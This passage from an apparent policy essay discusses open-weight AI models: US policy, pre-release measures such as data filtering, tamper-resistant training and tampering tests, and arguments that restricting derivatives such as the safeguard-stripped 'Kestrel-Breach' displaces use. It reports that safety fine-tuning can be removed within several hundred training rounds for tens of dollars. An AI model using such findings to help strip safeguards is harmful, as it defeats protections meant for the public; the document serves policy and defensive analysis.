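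American policy on open weights has so far favoured release. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish them. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to Chae and colleagues, it leaves out most open-weight models because it applies only above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in annual revenue. GLM-5.3's hacking ability has since intensified the dispute over releasing weights.

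### What developers can do before release

Hosts can act only after a developer has published the weights. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, many of which concern the period before release.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. One filtering method took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has substantially reduced what some models know about biological weapons. It may do little for a model like Kestrel, because attacking computer systems requires much of the same knowledge as defending them. Even a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

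A second approach is to train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Developers of these methods often report that the safeguards survive thousands of rounds of training meant to remove them, but when other researchers tested the methods, the best lasted only several hundred. Even thousands of rounds may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so Casper and colleagues are unsure whether this approach can ever be a serious barrier.

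Before release, developers can also try to remove their own model's safeguards to find out what others will be able to do with it. A staged release, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3, gives selected users access first, while the developer can still change its plans.

Casper and colleagues checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded language models reported. Six described filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, one published tampering tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some may have taken these measures without reporting them. A shared list could encourage tampering tests by recording how easily others removed each original model's safeguards.

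### The argument that restriction backfires

Gomes objects to relying on restrictions at all. If hosts and governments limit access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move to places where nobody can observe it. Countries without much computing power would also lose one of their few ways to build their own AI services. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the specialised chips that large models need.

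The evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither example involves a hub removing a model. The re-uploads after Civitai's ban are better evidence, though they undid only part of the ban's effect.

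The objection about poorer countries is stronger against bans on capable open models than against a list of individual derivatives. A clinic or ministry that wanted Kestrel could still download it after hubs had removed Kestrel-Breach. It would suffer if reviewers mistakenly listed useful local versions, for instance because training in another language had weakened their refusals. The organisation running the list should therefore accept appeals in many languages, unlike IFTAS, which handles them only in English.

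Gomes proposes building safeguards into the chips that run AI models. Secure hardware could record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines and require regular checks. These rules are poorly suited to Kestrel-Breach. Removing its safeguards took far too little computation to count as a large training run, and not everyone could download and run a model tied to approved machines. Existing chips would also stay in use for years without the new controls.

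Gomes's warning suggests that hosts should track where removed models reappear. After each removal, the organisation running the list could search other hubs and archives for the same hashes and record how many copies appeared and how often people downloaded them. If removals regularly moved most users to sites without safeguards or malware scanning, hosts would have good reason to prefer manual approval to deletion.
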